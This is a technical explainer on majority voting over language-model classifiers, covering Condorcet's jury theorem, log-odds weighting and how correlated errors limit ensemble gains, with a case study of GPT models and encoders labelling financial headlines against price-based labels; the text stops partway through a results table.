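# Does majority voting over language models improve accuracy? Large models, fine-tuned encoders and correlated errors

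## Majority voting and the two kinds of model

Majority voting means asking several models the same question and keeping the answer that most of them give. For example, if two models label the tone of a financial headline "positive" and a third labels it "negative", the majority label is "positive". Is that label more reliable than a single model's, and if so, by how much?

Mathematicians have studied majority voting in human panels since the eighteenth century. They found that if voters are equally accurate, are right more often than not, and make unrelated errors, the majority is right more often than any single voter. But when Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024) combined GPT models with much smaller ones on financial headlines in *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, voting barely improved accuracy. One possible reason is correlated errors, meaning that the models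 tend to fail on the same items. Another is unequal accuracy, which can keep voting from helping even when the models' errors are unrelated.

### How each kind of model labels a headline

A fine-tuned encoder is a small model that reads a text and outputs a label. The best-known family descends from Google's BERT. Developers train these models in two stages. First, they hide some of the words in a text and train the model to predict them from the words on both sides, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls masked language modeling. Then they fine-tune the model by adding a small output layer, feeding in examples that people have already labelled, and adjusting the model until its labels match the human ones. Given a new headline, the finished model computes a score for each permitted label and outputs the label with the highest score. FinBERT is a BERT model adapted to financial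 text. DistilRoBERTa is a compressed version of RoBERTa, a BERT variant that was trained for longer.

A large language model, such as the GPT, Claude and Llama models, learns to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. To get a label from it, a user writes a prompt containing an instruction, the permitted labels, the headline and perhaps a few worked examples. The model writes an answer, and a program extracts the label from it. This last step sometimes fails. In the stock-news test of *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026), the classifiers built on large language models returned 14 to 16 invalid or unreadable answers, while RoBERTa and FinBERT returned none. A voting scheme therefore needs a rule for missing votes, because a panel of three can tie if one vote is missing.

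There are decent reasons to expect the two kinds of model to make different mistakes. They differ greatly in size. *Optimizing Performance* (2024) puts FinBERT and DistilRoBERTa at roughly 80 to 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-4 at more than 100 billion. They also differ in training text, since a general language model learns from a very broad collection of writing and FinBERT has had extra training on financial text. The task labels may matter more. A fine-tuned encoder learns the conventions of the people who labelled its examples, such as whether a routine dividend announcement counts as "neutral", while a prompted model has only the prompt to go on. One would therefore expect the encoder to make mistakes on phrasing that its training set lacked, and the prompted model to make them where the annotators' convention departs from ordinary usage.

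The effect of the training objective is harder to isolate, because encoders and language models usually differ in everything else too. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) avoids this problem by training encoders and decoders (models of the next-word type) on the same data with the same recipe. An encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, even after the decoder was given additional training on masked words. The decoders did better on tasks that require writing text. So the objective affects which tasks a model is good at, but accuracy scores can't show whether it affects *which* headlines a model gets wrong. The two kinds of model are also less distinct than they seem. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) concludes that the best current way to build a strong encoder is to start from a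 decoder that already has extensive next-word training.

Larger models are not always more accurate, so the smallest model in a mixed panel may well be its strongest voter. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) reported an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, of 95% for a fine-tuned BERT on commodity headlines and 86% for GPT-4 with five worked examples. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with the newer GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard sets of reviews, news and encyclopedia entries, and the encoders matched or exceeded the prompted models. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models equalled or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, but most lost to one on genre and topic.

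### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result about majority votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its assumptions in modern form. There are two options, one of them correct, and every voter has the same probability p, above one half, of picking it. The voters are also independent, so learning that one is right does not change the chance that another is right. Under these assumptions, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100%.

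Later versions usually assume that votes are independent given the label. Among headlines whose correct label is "positive", for example, one model's vote would carry no information about another's. This assumption is stronger than it sounds, because three models that never see each other's answers can still all misjudge the same misleading headline.

For n independent voters, the probability that the majority is right is a binomial sum:

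P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. If three voters each have an accuracy of 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784, a gain of 8.4 percentage points over one voter. This probability rises to 0.837 with five voters, 0.874 with seven and about 0.901 with nine.

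Each extra pair of voters adds less than the pair before it. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, derive the size of the step. Two newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing panel stands one vote away from the opposite result. Either they turn a narrow error into a correct majority, for which both must be right, or they overturn a narrow correct majority, for which both must be wrong. With n = 2m + 1 voters already on the panel, the net change in accuracy is

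C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) · (2p − 1)

The last factor determines the sign. It is positive when p is above one half, zero when p equals one half, and negative when p is below one half, in which case every enlargement of the group lowers accuracy. Three independent voters, each with an accuracy of 0.4, have a majority-vote accuracy of only 0.352, and nine such voters have 0.267.

Sentiment labels often come in threes (positive, neutral, negative). List and Goodin (2001) extended Condorcet's theorem from two options to any number in *Epistemic Democracy*, though Lefort and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, it had been proved only for two. With more than two options, the most common answer wins, even if it has less than half the votes. Each voter's accuracy can be below one half, as long as the voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one.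 With enough independent voters, the correct option then wins almost surely. According to the encyclopedia entry, the other half of Condorcet's result, that accuracy improves steadily as the panel grows, is a conjecture for this case.

The number of voters needed can be large. List and Goodin calculate that if each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.5 and the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the correct option is the sole winner 66% of the time with 11 voters and 94% of the time with 51. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, it is the sole winner only 41% of the time with 11 voters, hardly better than one voter alone, and reaching 96.5% takes 1,001 voters. Panels of language models are usually far smaller than that.

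Small panels also need a way to break ties. If three independent voters each have an accuracy of 0.7 and their errors split evenly between two wrong labels, at least two voters are right 78.4% of the time, as before, but all three give different labels 9.5% of the time. Picking one of the three labels at random in those cases raises the panel's accuracy to about 81.6%.

The condition must also hold for each label separately, and a single accuracy figure can hide a label for which it fails. For example, models that label nearly all positive and negative headlines correctly but label most neutral ones positive may still have high overall accuracy. On neutral headlines, their most likely vote is "positive", so adding more such models makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

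### When the voters are unequal

The voters in a real panel rarely have equal accuracy. Suppose three independent voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 choose between two options. Under majority rule, the two weak voters overrule the strong one whenever they both disagree with it. This replaces a right answer with a wrong one in 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4% of cases and a wrong answer with a right one in 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%. The vote's accuracy is therefore 0.900 − 0.144 + 0.036 = 0.792, almost 11 points below that of the strong voter alone, even though the errors are uncorrelated.

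The remedy is to weight the votes. If the two options are equally likely beforehand and the voters are independent, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its option by p/(1 − p). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the best rule gives each voter the weight

w = ln( p / (1 − p) )

and chooses the option with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, gave it too. Machine-learning researchers know it as naive Bayes.

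In the example, the strong voter has a weight of 2.20 and each weak voter has 0.41. The two weak voters together have 0.81, so the strong voter decides alone and the panel keeps its accuracy of 0.9. Six voters of accuracy 0.6 would all have to agree to outweigh the strong voter. Any voter with an accuracy above about 0.69 should decide alone against two voters of accuracy 0.6.

Small differences in accuracy can change which voting rule is best. Shapley and Grofman consider a panel with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, where the best voter should again decide alone. If the weakest voter's accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.65, plain majority voting becomes optimal. Weak voters can also help a panel with stronger members. In their panel of two voters at 0.9 and three at 0.6, the weighted vote follows the strong pair when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't. Its accuracy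 is 0.927, higher than that of any single member.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding weights for language models choosing among K options. Each weight is ln( (K − 1)p / (1 − p) ), provided that the votes are independent and errors fall evenly on the wrong options. Agreement between weak voters counts for more when there are more wrong options. With three labels, the third voter in the example needs an accuracy of about 0.82 to override the other two, up from 0.69 with two labels, and its accuracy of 0.9 is still high enough. When all members are equally accurate, their weights are equal and plain majority voting is the best rule available.

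All of this requires knowing the models' accuracies, which normally takes labelled test items. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) point out in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that when the accuracies are unknown, no single rule is best for every set of values they might have. Using estimates can also fail, because a model that gets every item in a small sample right receives an infinite weight.

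### Three yardsticks for a vote

Whether a vote works depends on what it is compared with. The lowest bar is usually the average member's accuracy, which is what one would expect from picking a model from the panel at random. The best member is the comparison that matters to someone who could use that model without running the others. The independent-vote benchmark is the accuracy the vote would reach if every member kept its accuracy but erred independently of the rest. The table gives all three for the panels above, with two options throughout, and adds the result of log-odds weighting.

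| Accuracies of the members | Average member | Best member | Independent-vote benchmark | Weighted vote, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.792 | 0.900 |
| 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.617 | 0.700 | 0.673 | 0.700 |
| 0.65, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.720 | 0.900 | 0.877 | 0.927 |

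In three of the five rows, the majority vote is more accurate than the average member but less accurate than the best one. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the average member. In *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) give the example of one voter who is always right and two who are each right 28% of the time. The voters' average accuracy is 52%, but the majority is right only 48% of the time.

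Comparing the vote with its best member slightly favors the member if researchers pick it using the same test items on which they score the vote, because the top score in any sample is partly luck. In a fair comparison, researchers pick the best model on one set of items and test it against the vote on another.

Only the independent-vote benchmark isolates the effect of correlation. Suppose a panel of three models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.79 by majority vote. Independent voters with those accuracies would score the same, so correlation isn't needed to explain why the panel does worse than its best member. If the panel had scored 0.74 instead, the five-point shortfall would have to come from overlap in the models' errors, or from chance if the test was small.

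## How correlated errors reduce what a vote can gain

A majority vote corrects a model's mistake only if most of the panel gets that item right. When members tend to fail on the same items, the vote can correct fewer mistakes, even if each member's accuracy is unchanged. The loss depends on how much their errors overlap and on which items.

### Measuring the overlap between two models

Give each model a 1 for every item it gets right and a 0 for every item it gets wrong. The error correlation, ρ, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two such records. At ρ = 0, one model's error says nothing about the other's. At ρ = 1, the two models fail on exactly the same items. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, the probability that both are wrong on an item is

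P(both wrong) = e₁·e₂ + ρ · √( e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂) )

The first term is the probability that both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the excess due to correlation. Replacing the error rates with the accuracies p₁ and p₂ gives the probability that both models are right.

Two models with an accuracy of 0.7 are both wrong on 9% of items if their errors are independent, on 17.4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and on 30% if the correlation is 1. The same correlation causes a larger relative increase for more accurate models. At an accuracy of 0.95, a correlation of 0.4 raises the joint error rate from 0.25% to 2.15%, almost ninefold.

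Two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so the joint error rate is at most the smaller of e₁ and e₂. This also limits ρ when the accuracies differ. For models with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, ρ can't exceed 0.41, so a moderate correlation between a strong and a weak model can mean that the weak model fails on every item that the strong one gets wrong.

Two models can agree often without having correlated errors. On a task with two options, two models with an accuracy of 0.95 and independent errors give the same answer 90.5% of the time, because both are usually right.

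### The effective number of votes

Suppose n voters all have accuracy p and every pair has the same error correlation ρ. The vote share is the fraction of them that are right on an item. Each vote has variance p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρ·p(1 − p). Adding these up and dividing by n² gives

Var(vote share) = p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For m independent voters, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

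effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is Kish's effective sample size, which survey statisticians use when respondents come in clusters, such as neighbourhoods, whose members resemble one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of about 0.39 for a panel of nine language models. Nine voters with that correlation are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes.

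As n grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with a correlation of 0.39 can never count as more than about 2.6 votes. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of only 0.1, who count as about ten independent voters.

This limit assumes that the correlation stays the same as the panel grows. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) instead model the correlation as c·N^(−β), where N is the team size. The effective number levels off at 1/c if β is zero, but keeps growing, roughly as N^β/c, if β is between zero and one. They fitted this curve to teams of up to 30 language-model agents. On arithmetic problems with free-form answers, the variety of answers kept growing with team size when the agents did not see one another's work. But the effective number calculated from right-or-wrong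 records levelled off in every condition.

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, not how accurate the vote is, so putting 2.2 into Condorcet's formula as the number of voters does not give the accuracy of the nine-member panel. Calculating that accuracy requires an assumption about how the errors are spread over items.

### Three correlated voters

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, works out the accuracy of three voters under a simple assumption of this sort. Every item has its own chance of success, π, which is the same for all three models. It is close to 1 on easy items and close to 0 on misleading ones. Once π is fixed, the models err independently, so all of the correlation comes from the variation in π between items. Zhang lets π follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters

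a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

These values give each voter an average accuracy of p and each pair a correlation of ρ. On an item with chance π, the majority is right with probability 3π² − 2π³. Averaging over all items gives

M(ρ) = p · [p + ρ(1 − p)] · [3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)] / (1 + ρ)

If each model has an accuracy of 0.7 and the correlation is 0.4, the probability that two given models are both right is the average of π², which is 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.574. The probability that all three are right is the average of π³, which is 0.500. The vote's accuracy is therefore 3 × 0.574 − 2 × 0.500 = 0.722. With independent errors it would be 0.784, so the correlation removes about three quarters of the vote's gain over a single model.

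The table shows the same calculation for other correlations. Its last two columns give the values that the effective number of votes and the accuracy approach as the panel grows.

| ρ | Effective votes, three voters | Accuracy, three voters | Effective votes, unlimited panel | Accuracy, unlimited panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.784 | no limit | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 0.745 | 5.00 | 0.818 |
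| 0.4 | 1.67 | 0.722 | 2.50 | 0.746 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.708 | 1.67 | 0.716 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.702 | 1.25 | 0.703 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 1.00 | 0.700 |

A correlation of 0.2 between models' errors removes nearly half of the accuracy gain from a three-model vote. At 0.6 or above, even a vote over an unlimited number of models is less than two points more accurate than one model.

### Why the pairwise correlation does not settle the result

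The beta distribution is only one way to produce a given correlation. For three equally accurate voters with the same correlation between every pair,

P(majority right) = 3 · P(two given voters both right) − 2 · P(all three right)

The accuracies and the pairwise correlation determine the first term. The second depends on how often all three are right together, a third-order moment that pairwise figures limit but do not fully determine.

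Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, computes how much panels with the same accuracy and correlation can still differ. In his example, three voters each have an accuracy of 0.75 and each pair has a correlation of 0.2, so any two of them are both right on 60% of items. The table shows several panels with these values, and independent voters for comparison. The beta row uses Zhang's model, and the other rows are Kaniovski's.

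| Panel | All three right | Exactly two | Exactly one | None | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voters | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.141 | 0.016 | 0.844 |
| ρ = 0.2, worst case | 0.550 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.700 |
| ρ = 0.2, beta distribution | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.800 |
| ρ = 0.2, closest to independence | 0.478 | 0.366 | 0.084 | 0.072 | 0.844 |
| ρ = 0.2, best case | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

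In the worst case, the vote is less accurate than a single member. In the best case, it is more accurate than a vote among independent members, because all the members are wrong on the same tenth of the items and wrong members are never a majority on the others.

The row labelled "closest to independence" illustrates one of Kaniovski's theorems. Among all panels with a given accuracy and correlation, he picks the one whose probabilities differ least from those of independent voters, measured by squared distance. If the voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, the correlation does not affect the accuracy of that panel's majority vote. Here, it makes "all three right" more likely by 0.056 and "exactly two right" less likely by the same amount, so their sum stays at 0.844. The result fails if the voters differ in accuracy. Kaniovski also proves that if all correlations beyond the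 pairwise ones are zero, positive correlation makes a majority vote of competent voters less accurate, which fits the usual intuition. In this example, the accuracy falls to 0.788.

Most of this range is impossible if the correlation comes only from a chance of success that varies between items but is the same for all three models. With an accuracy of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.2, the vote's accuracy must then be between 0.78 and 0.84, which is better than one model but worse than independent voters. Real panels of language models can fall outside these limits because their members also differ in which items they find hard. Even within the limits, knowing the correlation leaves the vote's accuracy uncertain by several points.

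### When a larger panel stops improving

The two ends of that narrower range have the same individual accuracies, the same correlation and the same ceiling of five effective votes, but their majority-vote accuracies differ as the panel grows. At the upper end, every model fails on 6.25% of the items and has a 0.8 chance of success on each of the others. Three voters score 0.84, but adding more can never raise accuracy above 93.75%, because every model fails on the remaining items. At the lower end, every model succeeds on 37.5% of the items and has a 0.6 chance of success on each of the others. Three voters score only 0.78, but a large enough panel gets nearly everything right, because each model is more likely than not to be right on every item.

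Aksu states the general rule for two options. Suppose the votes are independent once the factors the voters share are fixed. As the panel grows, the share of correct votes on each item approaches the typical voter's chance of being right on it. The majority is eventually right where this chance is above one half, wrong where it is below, and right half the time where it is exactly one half. An unlimited panel's error rate, or error floor, is therefore the share of situations in which the chance is below one half, plus half the share in which it is exactly one half. If shared factors never push the chance below one half, correlation slows the vote's improvement without stopping it.

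In the beta model with an accuracy of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.4, a voter's chance of answering correctly is below one half on 25.4% of items, and a majority vote with unlimited voters gets those items wrong. A single model errs on 30% of items, so unlimited voting removes less than a sixth of the errors.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a floor from a different model. Each language model has a hidden score on every item, made up of a part common to all the models and a part of its own, both normally distributed. The model errs when its score falls below a threshold. If all models have accuracy α and the correlation between their hidden scores is r, the error rate of an unlimited panel is

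floor = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √r )

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The floor is above zero whenever r is positive and α is below 1. No rule based only on the votes can reach a lower error rate in this model, so reweighting the votes would not help.

The hidden correlation r is usually larger than the right-or-wrong correlation ρ. For models with an accuracy of 0.7, an r of 0.55 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.36. Turkmen and colleagues measured an average r of 0.55 among 12 language models on medical exam questions converted to true-or-false items. At an accuracy of 0.7, the formula then gives a floor of Φ(−0.524/0.742) = Φ(−0.707), or 24%. On film reviews, where models judged whether the reviewer liked the film, the average r was 0.90 and accuracies ranged from 91% to 96%. If every model had an accuracy of 94%, the error floor for an unlimited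 panel would be 5.1%, compared with 6% for a single model.

These floors come from idealised panels, but the Gaussian model fits the medical data well. In errors simulated from it, the number of language models failing together on an item followed nearly the same distribution as in the real records. At an accuracy of 0.7 and a right-or-wrong correlation of 0.4, the Gaussian floor is about 25%, almost the same as the beta floor, so the choice between the two error models makes little difference here.

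*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) proves that, under some mild conditions, a large population still converges on the right answer if the average correlation between voters becomes small as the population grows. This can happen in a social network where each person influences only a few others. It seems unlikely for language models trained on overlapping text, since each new model would share that text with all the earlier ones. A result by Dietrich and List, which Pivato summarises, fits language models better: if all voters rely on a small set of unreliable sources, even a very large population is no more reliable than those sources.

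With three or more labels, a large panel can pick the right label with less than half the votes, as long as no wrong label gets more. Suppose there are three labels and each model labels a headline correctly with probability 0.45. If the wrong votes split evenly, each wrong label gets 27.5% and a large panel picks the right one. If the wrong votes all go to one label, that label gets 55% and a large panel picks it. Each model's record of right and wrong answers can be identical in the two cases.

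### Where the correlation comes from

**Unequal difficulty.** Even models with nothing in common have correlated errors if some items are harder than others. Suppose each model has a 0.95 chance of answering correctly on the easy half of the items and a 0.55 chance on the hard half. Models that err independently within each half have an overall accuracy of 0.75 and an error correlation of 0.21. A majority vote of three such models has an accuracy of 0.784, compared with 0.844 for three fully independent models with the same individual accuracy.

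Estimates of how much of the correlation between models' errors is due to question difficulty vary widely, partly because researchers measure difficulty in different ways. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) compares two statistical models of the answers that 72 language models gave to questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. One accounts only for differences in ability between the language models, and the other also gives each question its own difficulty. The paper reports that adding difficulty sharply reduces the remaining correlation between language models. But this method estimates difficulty from the language models' failures, so it can't distinguish a hard question from one that most of them get wrong because they share a misconception.

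Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item. When he shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way accounted for little of the correlation. It also explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or 13.5% when he divided difficulty into ten levels, so the items that confuse people are evidently not always the ones that confuse models.

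Having language models rate the difficulty of the items they label does little to correct for correlated errors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), adjusting for such ratings removed between 0% and 35% of the extra variance that correlated judgments cause. One reason is that the models rated almost every item as easy, and one model placed all 250 items in the two lowest difficulty levels.

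Repeated answers from a single model show the effect of the question most clearly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines teams made up of repeated answers to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Once the average error for each question and run was subtracted, the correlations between two team members' errors were between −0.010 and 0.032, practically zero. Across questions, the median correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. The members were nearly useless as a check on one another because they shared each question's average error, even though their remaining errors were independent. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Some runs used different prompt versions, and for one model the correlation reached 0.65 when only the question's average error was subtracted and the effect of the run was left in.

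Errors in the answer key can make models' mistakes look correlated, because models that answer correctly are marked wrong on the same items. Suppose three models on a two-option task are each right 95% of the time and err independently, but 5% of the recorded labels are wrong. Each model's measured accuracy is then 90.5%, and the measured error correlation is 0.45. The majority vote is right on 99.3% of items but scores only 94.3%. Independent voters with a measured accuracy of 90.5% would score 97.5%, so the wrong labels alone produce a shortfall of about three points.

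Such labels are common enough to matter. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) groups the label errors it found by cause. Some come from the way a benchmark was built, for instance when an automatic rule marks an answer as correct because it meets a formal requirement. Others are mistakes that later benchmarks copied from their sources. In others, no single answer is clearly best, a familiar problem with sentiment labels. Still, label errors do not always explain much of the models' error. The audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of items as possible label errors, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%.

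A label can also be accurate but impossible to predict from the information available. If a test labels a headline "positive" when the share price later rises, an unrelated event can move the price the other way, and all the models that read the headline correctly are then marked wrong together.

Models may also make the same errors because they share a misleading association or bias. Zhang recorded daily buy or sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, they all said "buy" more than 95% of the time, both in calm markets and after falls. The error correlation was 0.96, which makes the three models worth 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters of the same average accuracy. Unpredictable price movements also contribute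 to the error correlation, because models that always say "buy" are right or wrong together whatever the reason for a movement.

Comparing models' wrong answers helps show whether they tend toward the same errors or the questions are just hard. The main measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is how often two models agree when both are wrong. If two models both miss a four-option question and choose among the three wrong options at random, they pick the same one a third of the time. More agreement than this suggests a shared tendency, though not necessarily a shared flaw. According to the paper, some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and accurate models may prefer them for that reason. The measure is useless on two-option tasks because two wrong answers are always the same.

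Software engineers met a similar problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on the output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts Eckhardt and Lee's theoretical result that separately written programs can't be assumed to fail independently. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way, and Bishop later found that gaps and ambiguities in the specification were an important cause of shared faults. A labelling prompt that never defines "neutral" could likewise lead several language models to make the same mistakes. But Hatton later found that using several versions could still improve reliability in practice, even if they weren't independent.

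### Independent given what?

Jury theorems usually assume that models' errors are independent given the label, and all three sources of correlation break that assumption. If one model gets a headline with the recorded label "positive" wrong, that headline is more likely to be hard, more likely to be mislabelled, and more likely to have wording that leads models to a particular wrong answer. Each of these makes the next model more likely to get it wrong too.

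Models' errors can be correlated across a whole test even when they are independent within each label. This happens, for example, if the models are all right on 95% of positive headlines but only 55% of negative ones, because they all make more errors on the negative headlines. A positive correlation across the whole test is therefore not enough to show that errors are dependent within a label. To find that out, researchers have to measure the correlation within each label.

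The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains correlation between votes in terms of common causes. Voters who don't influence one another can still share evidence, concepts, methods or distracting circumstances, each of which makes their votes correlated. If all the common causes are held fixed, the votes become independent. For language models, the common causes would include the text of the item, the prompt and whatever the models have learned from the same sources.

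However, Condorcet's conclusion also requires voters to be right more often than not under every combination of the fixed facts, which becomes harder to satisfy as more facts are fixed. A model may well be right more often than not on positive headlines in general, but this is much less likely on positive headlines that report a smaller loss than expected and contain several negative words. The encyclopedia calls this the tension between independence and competence, because independence is plausible only if many facts are fixed and competence only if few are.

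Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution, which the entry sets out, still assumes that votes are independent given their common causes, but it weakens the competence requirement. A voter's chance of being right may fall below one half in some circumstances, as long as it is above one half by any given margin at least as often as it is below by that margin. Under this condition, a majority vote still becomes more accurate as the panel grows. Its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances make voters more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which voters are equally likely to be right or wrong.

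## An experiment with GPT models and encoders on financial headlines

In August 2024, Lefort and colleagues tested Condorcet's prediction on a panel of GPT models and small fine-tuned encoders. Each model labelled financial headlines as positive, negative or neutral, and a majority vote combined the labels. The models were all better than chance and about equally accurate, so voting should have visibly improved accuracy if their errors were independent. Instead, the vote scored almost exactly the same as the best single model. The result applies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and not to their successors.

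The same group described the experiment in two other papers. *Optimizing Performance*, submitted on 22 August 2024, contains much of the detail on method. *When Small Wins Big* (Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues, 2024) also reports no gain from voting. The three papers share a research group, a labelling method and most of their models, so they count as one result.

### How a headline got its label

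The group collected more than 3,700 Bloomberg "market wraps", daily summaries by financial journalists, from January 2010 to January 2024. GPT-4 then turned each summary into short headlines with one piece of information each, so one of the models under test had written the test items.

GPT-4 also listed the tickers that each headline concerned. A ticker is the code for a traded asset or index, such as a company's shares, the S&P 500 or crude oil futures. From there the labelling was automatic, as *Optimizing Performance* describes:

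1. For each ticker, a program computed the percentage price change on the day after publication.
2. It compared this change with the ticker's own daily changes over the previous five years.
3. A change above the 60th percentile counted as positive, one below the 30th percentile as negative, and anything between as neutral.
4. If a headline had several tickers, the median of their labels became the headline's label.

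The paper reports about 65,000 rows of data, but its label counts add up to 61,251: 25,795 positive (42%), 19,254 negative (31%) and 16,202 neutral (27%). These shares largely result from the cut-offs, which would produce 40%, 30% and 30% if price changes after the news had the same distribution as those in the previous five years.

The label therefore records a market outcome, and a person judging the tone of the same text may well disagree with it. *FinMarBa* (Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same data, gives an example from an older, hand-labelled collection. A company reported that its half-year net loss had widened from €2.3 million to €4.8 million. The annotators labelled this negative, but the share price rose the next day.

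The rows below come from *financial headlines market based*, the sample that the group released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. All the rows are from January 2010.

| Headline | Day | Recorded price change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 Sees 1.6 Percent Increase, Hits 15-Month High | 4 | S&P 500 index, +1.60% | Positive |
| Dollar Slumps Amid Worldwide Manufacturing Improvement | 4 | Dollar fund, −0.69%; world share fund, +2.06% | Neutral |
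| U.S. Job Market Contracts with 85,000 Jobs Lost in December | 8 | S&P 500 fund, +0.33% | Positive |
| U.S. Stocks Rally Amid Corporate Profit Optimism | 8 | S&P 500 index, +0.29% | Neutral |
| VIX Falls to 20-Month Low, Signaling Decreased Market Volatility | 8 | VIX, −4.88% | Negative |

Several of these labels would surprise a reader who judged the headlines by tone. The dollar headline is neutral because its two tickers moved in opposite directions. The VIX measures expected volatility in US shares, so a fall usually signals calm, but the rule treats it like a fall in any other ticker. The two middle rows from 8 January are the oddest. Job losses are "positive" and a stock rally is "neutral" because GPT-4 matched one headline to a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and the other to the index itself, and the two landed on different sides of a cut-off. A model could not infer from the wording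 of the headlines which ticker applied.

The papers describe the price change as the next day's, but in the released sample it is often the change that the headline itself reports. The S&P 500 row above is one example. In another, a headline about a 6.8% fall in Marks & Spencer shares has a recorded change of −6.79%. A model can get such items right by repeating the direction stated in the text, while on the job-loss headline it has to guess how the market moved. Mixing very easy items with nearly unpredictable ones is enough to make the models' errors correlated.

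The group checked the labels by simulating an investment strategy that followed them, and the strategy did much better than their benchmark. This is weak evidence that the labels capture sentiment, because they were derived from the price changes and so gave the strategy a built-in advantage. *Optimizing Performance* acknowledges this when it mentions look-ahead bias.

### Scores before and after fine-tuning

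Lefort and colleagues first tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, FinBERT and a DistilRoBERTa model for financial news without training any of them on these labels. The two encoders had already been fine-tuned on financial sentiment. FinBERT, for instance, had learned from sentences that people had labelled for tone, whereas this test scored it on prices.

The group then fine-tuned three of the models on 70% of the headlines and kept the rest for testing. They could not fine-tune GPT-4 at the time, but expected it to perform about as well as the others. In the table, precision is how often a model is correct when it assigns a label, recall is the share of headlines with that label that the model finds, and the F-score combines the two.

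| Model | F-score before | F-score after | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
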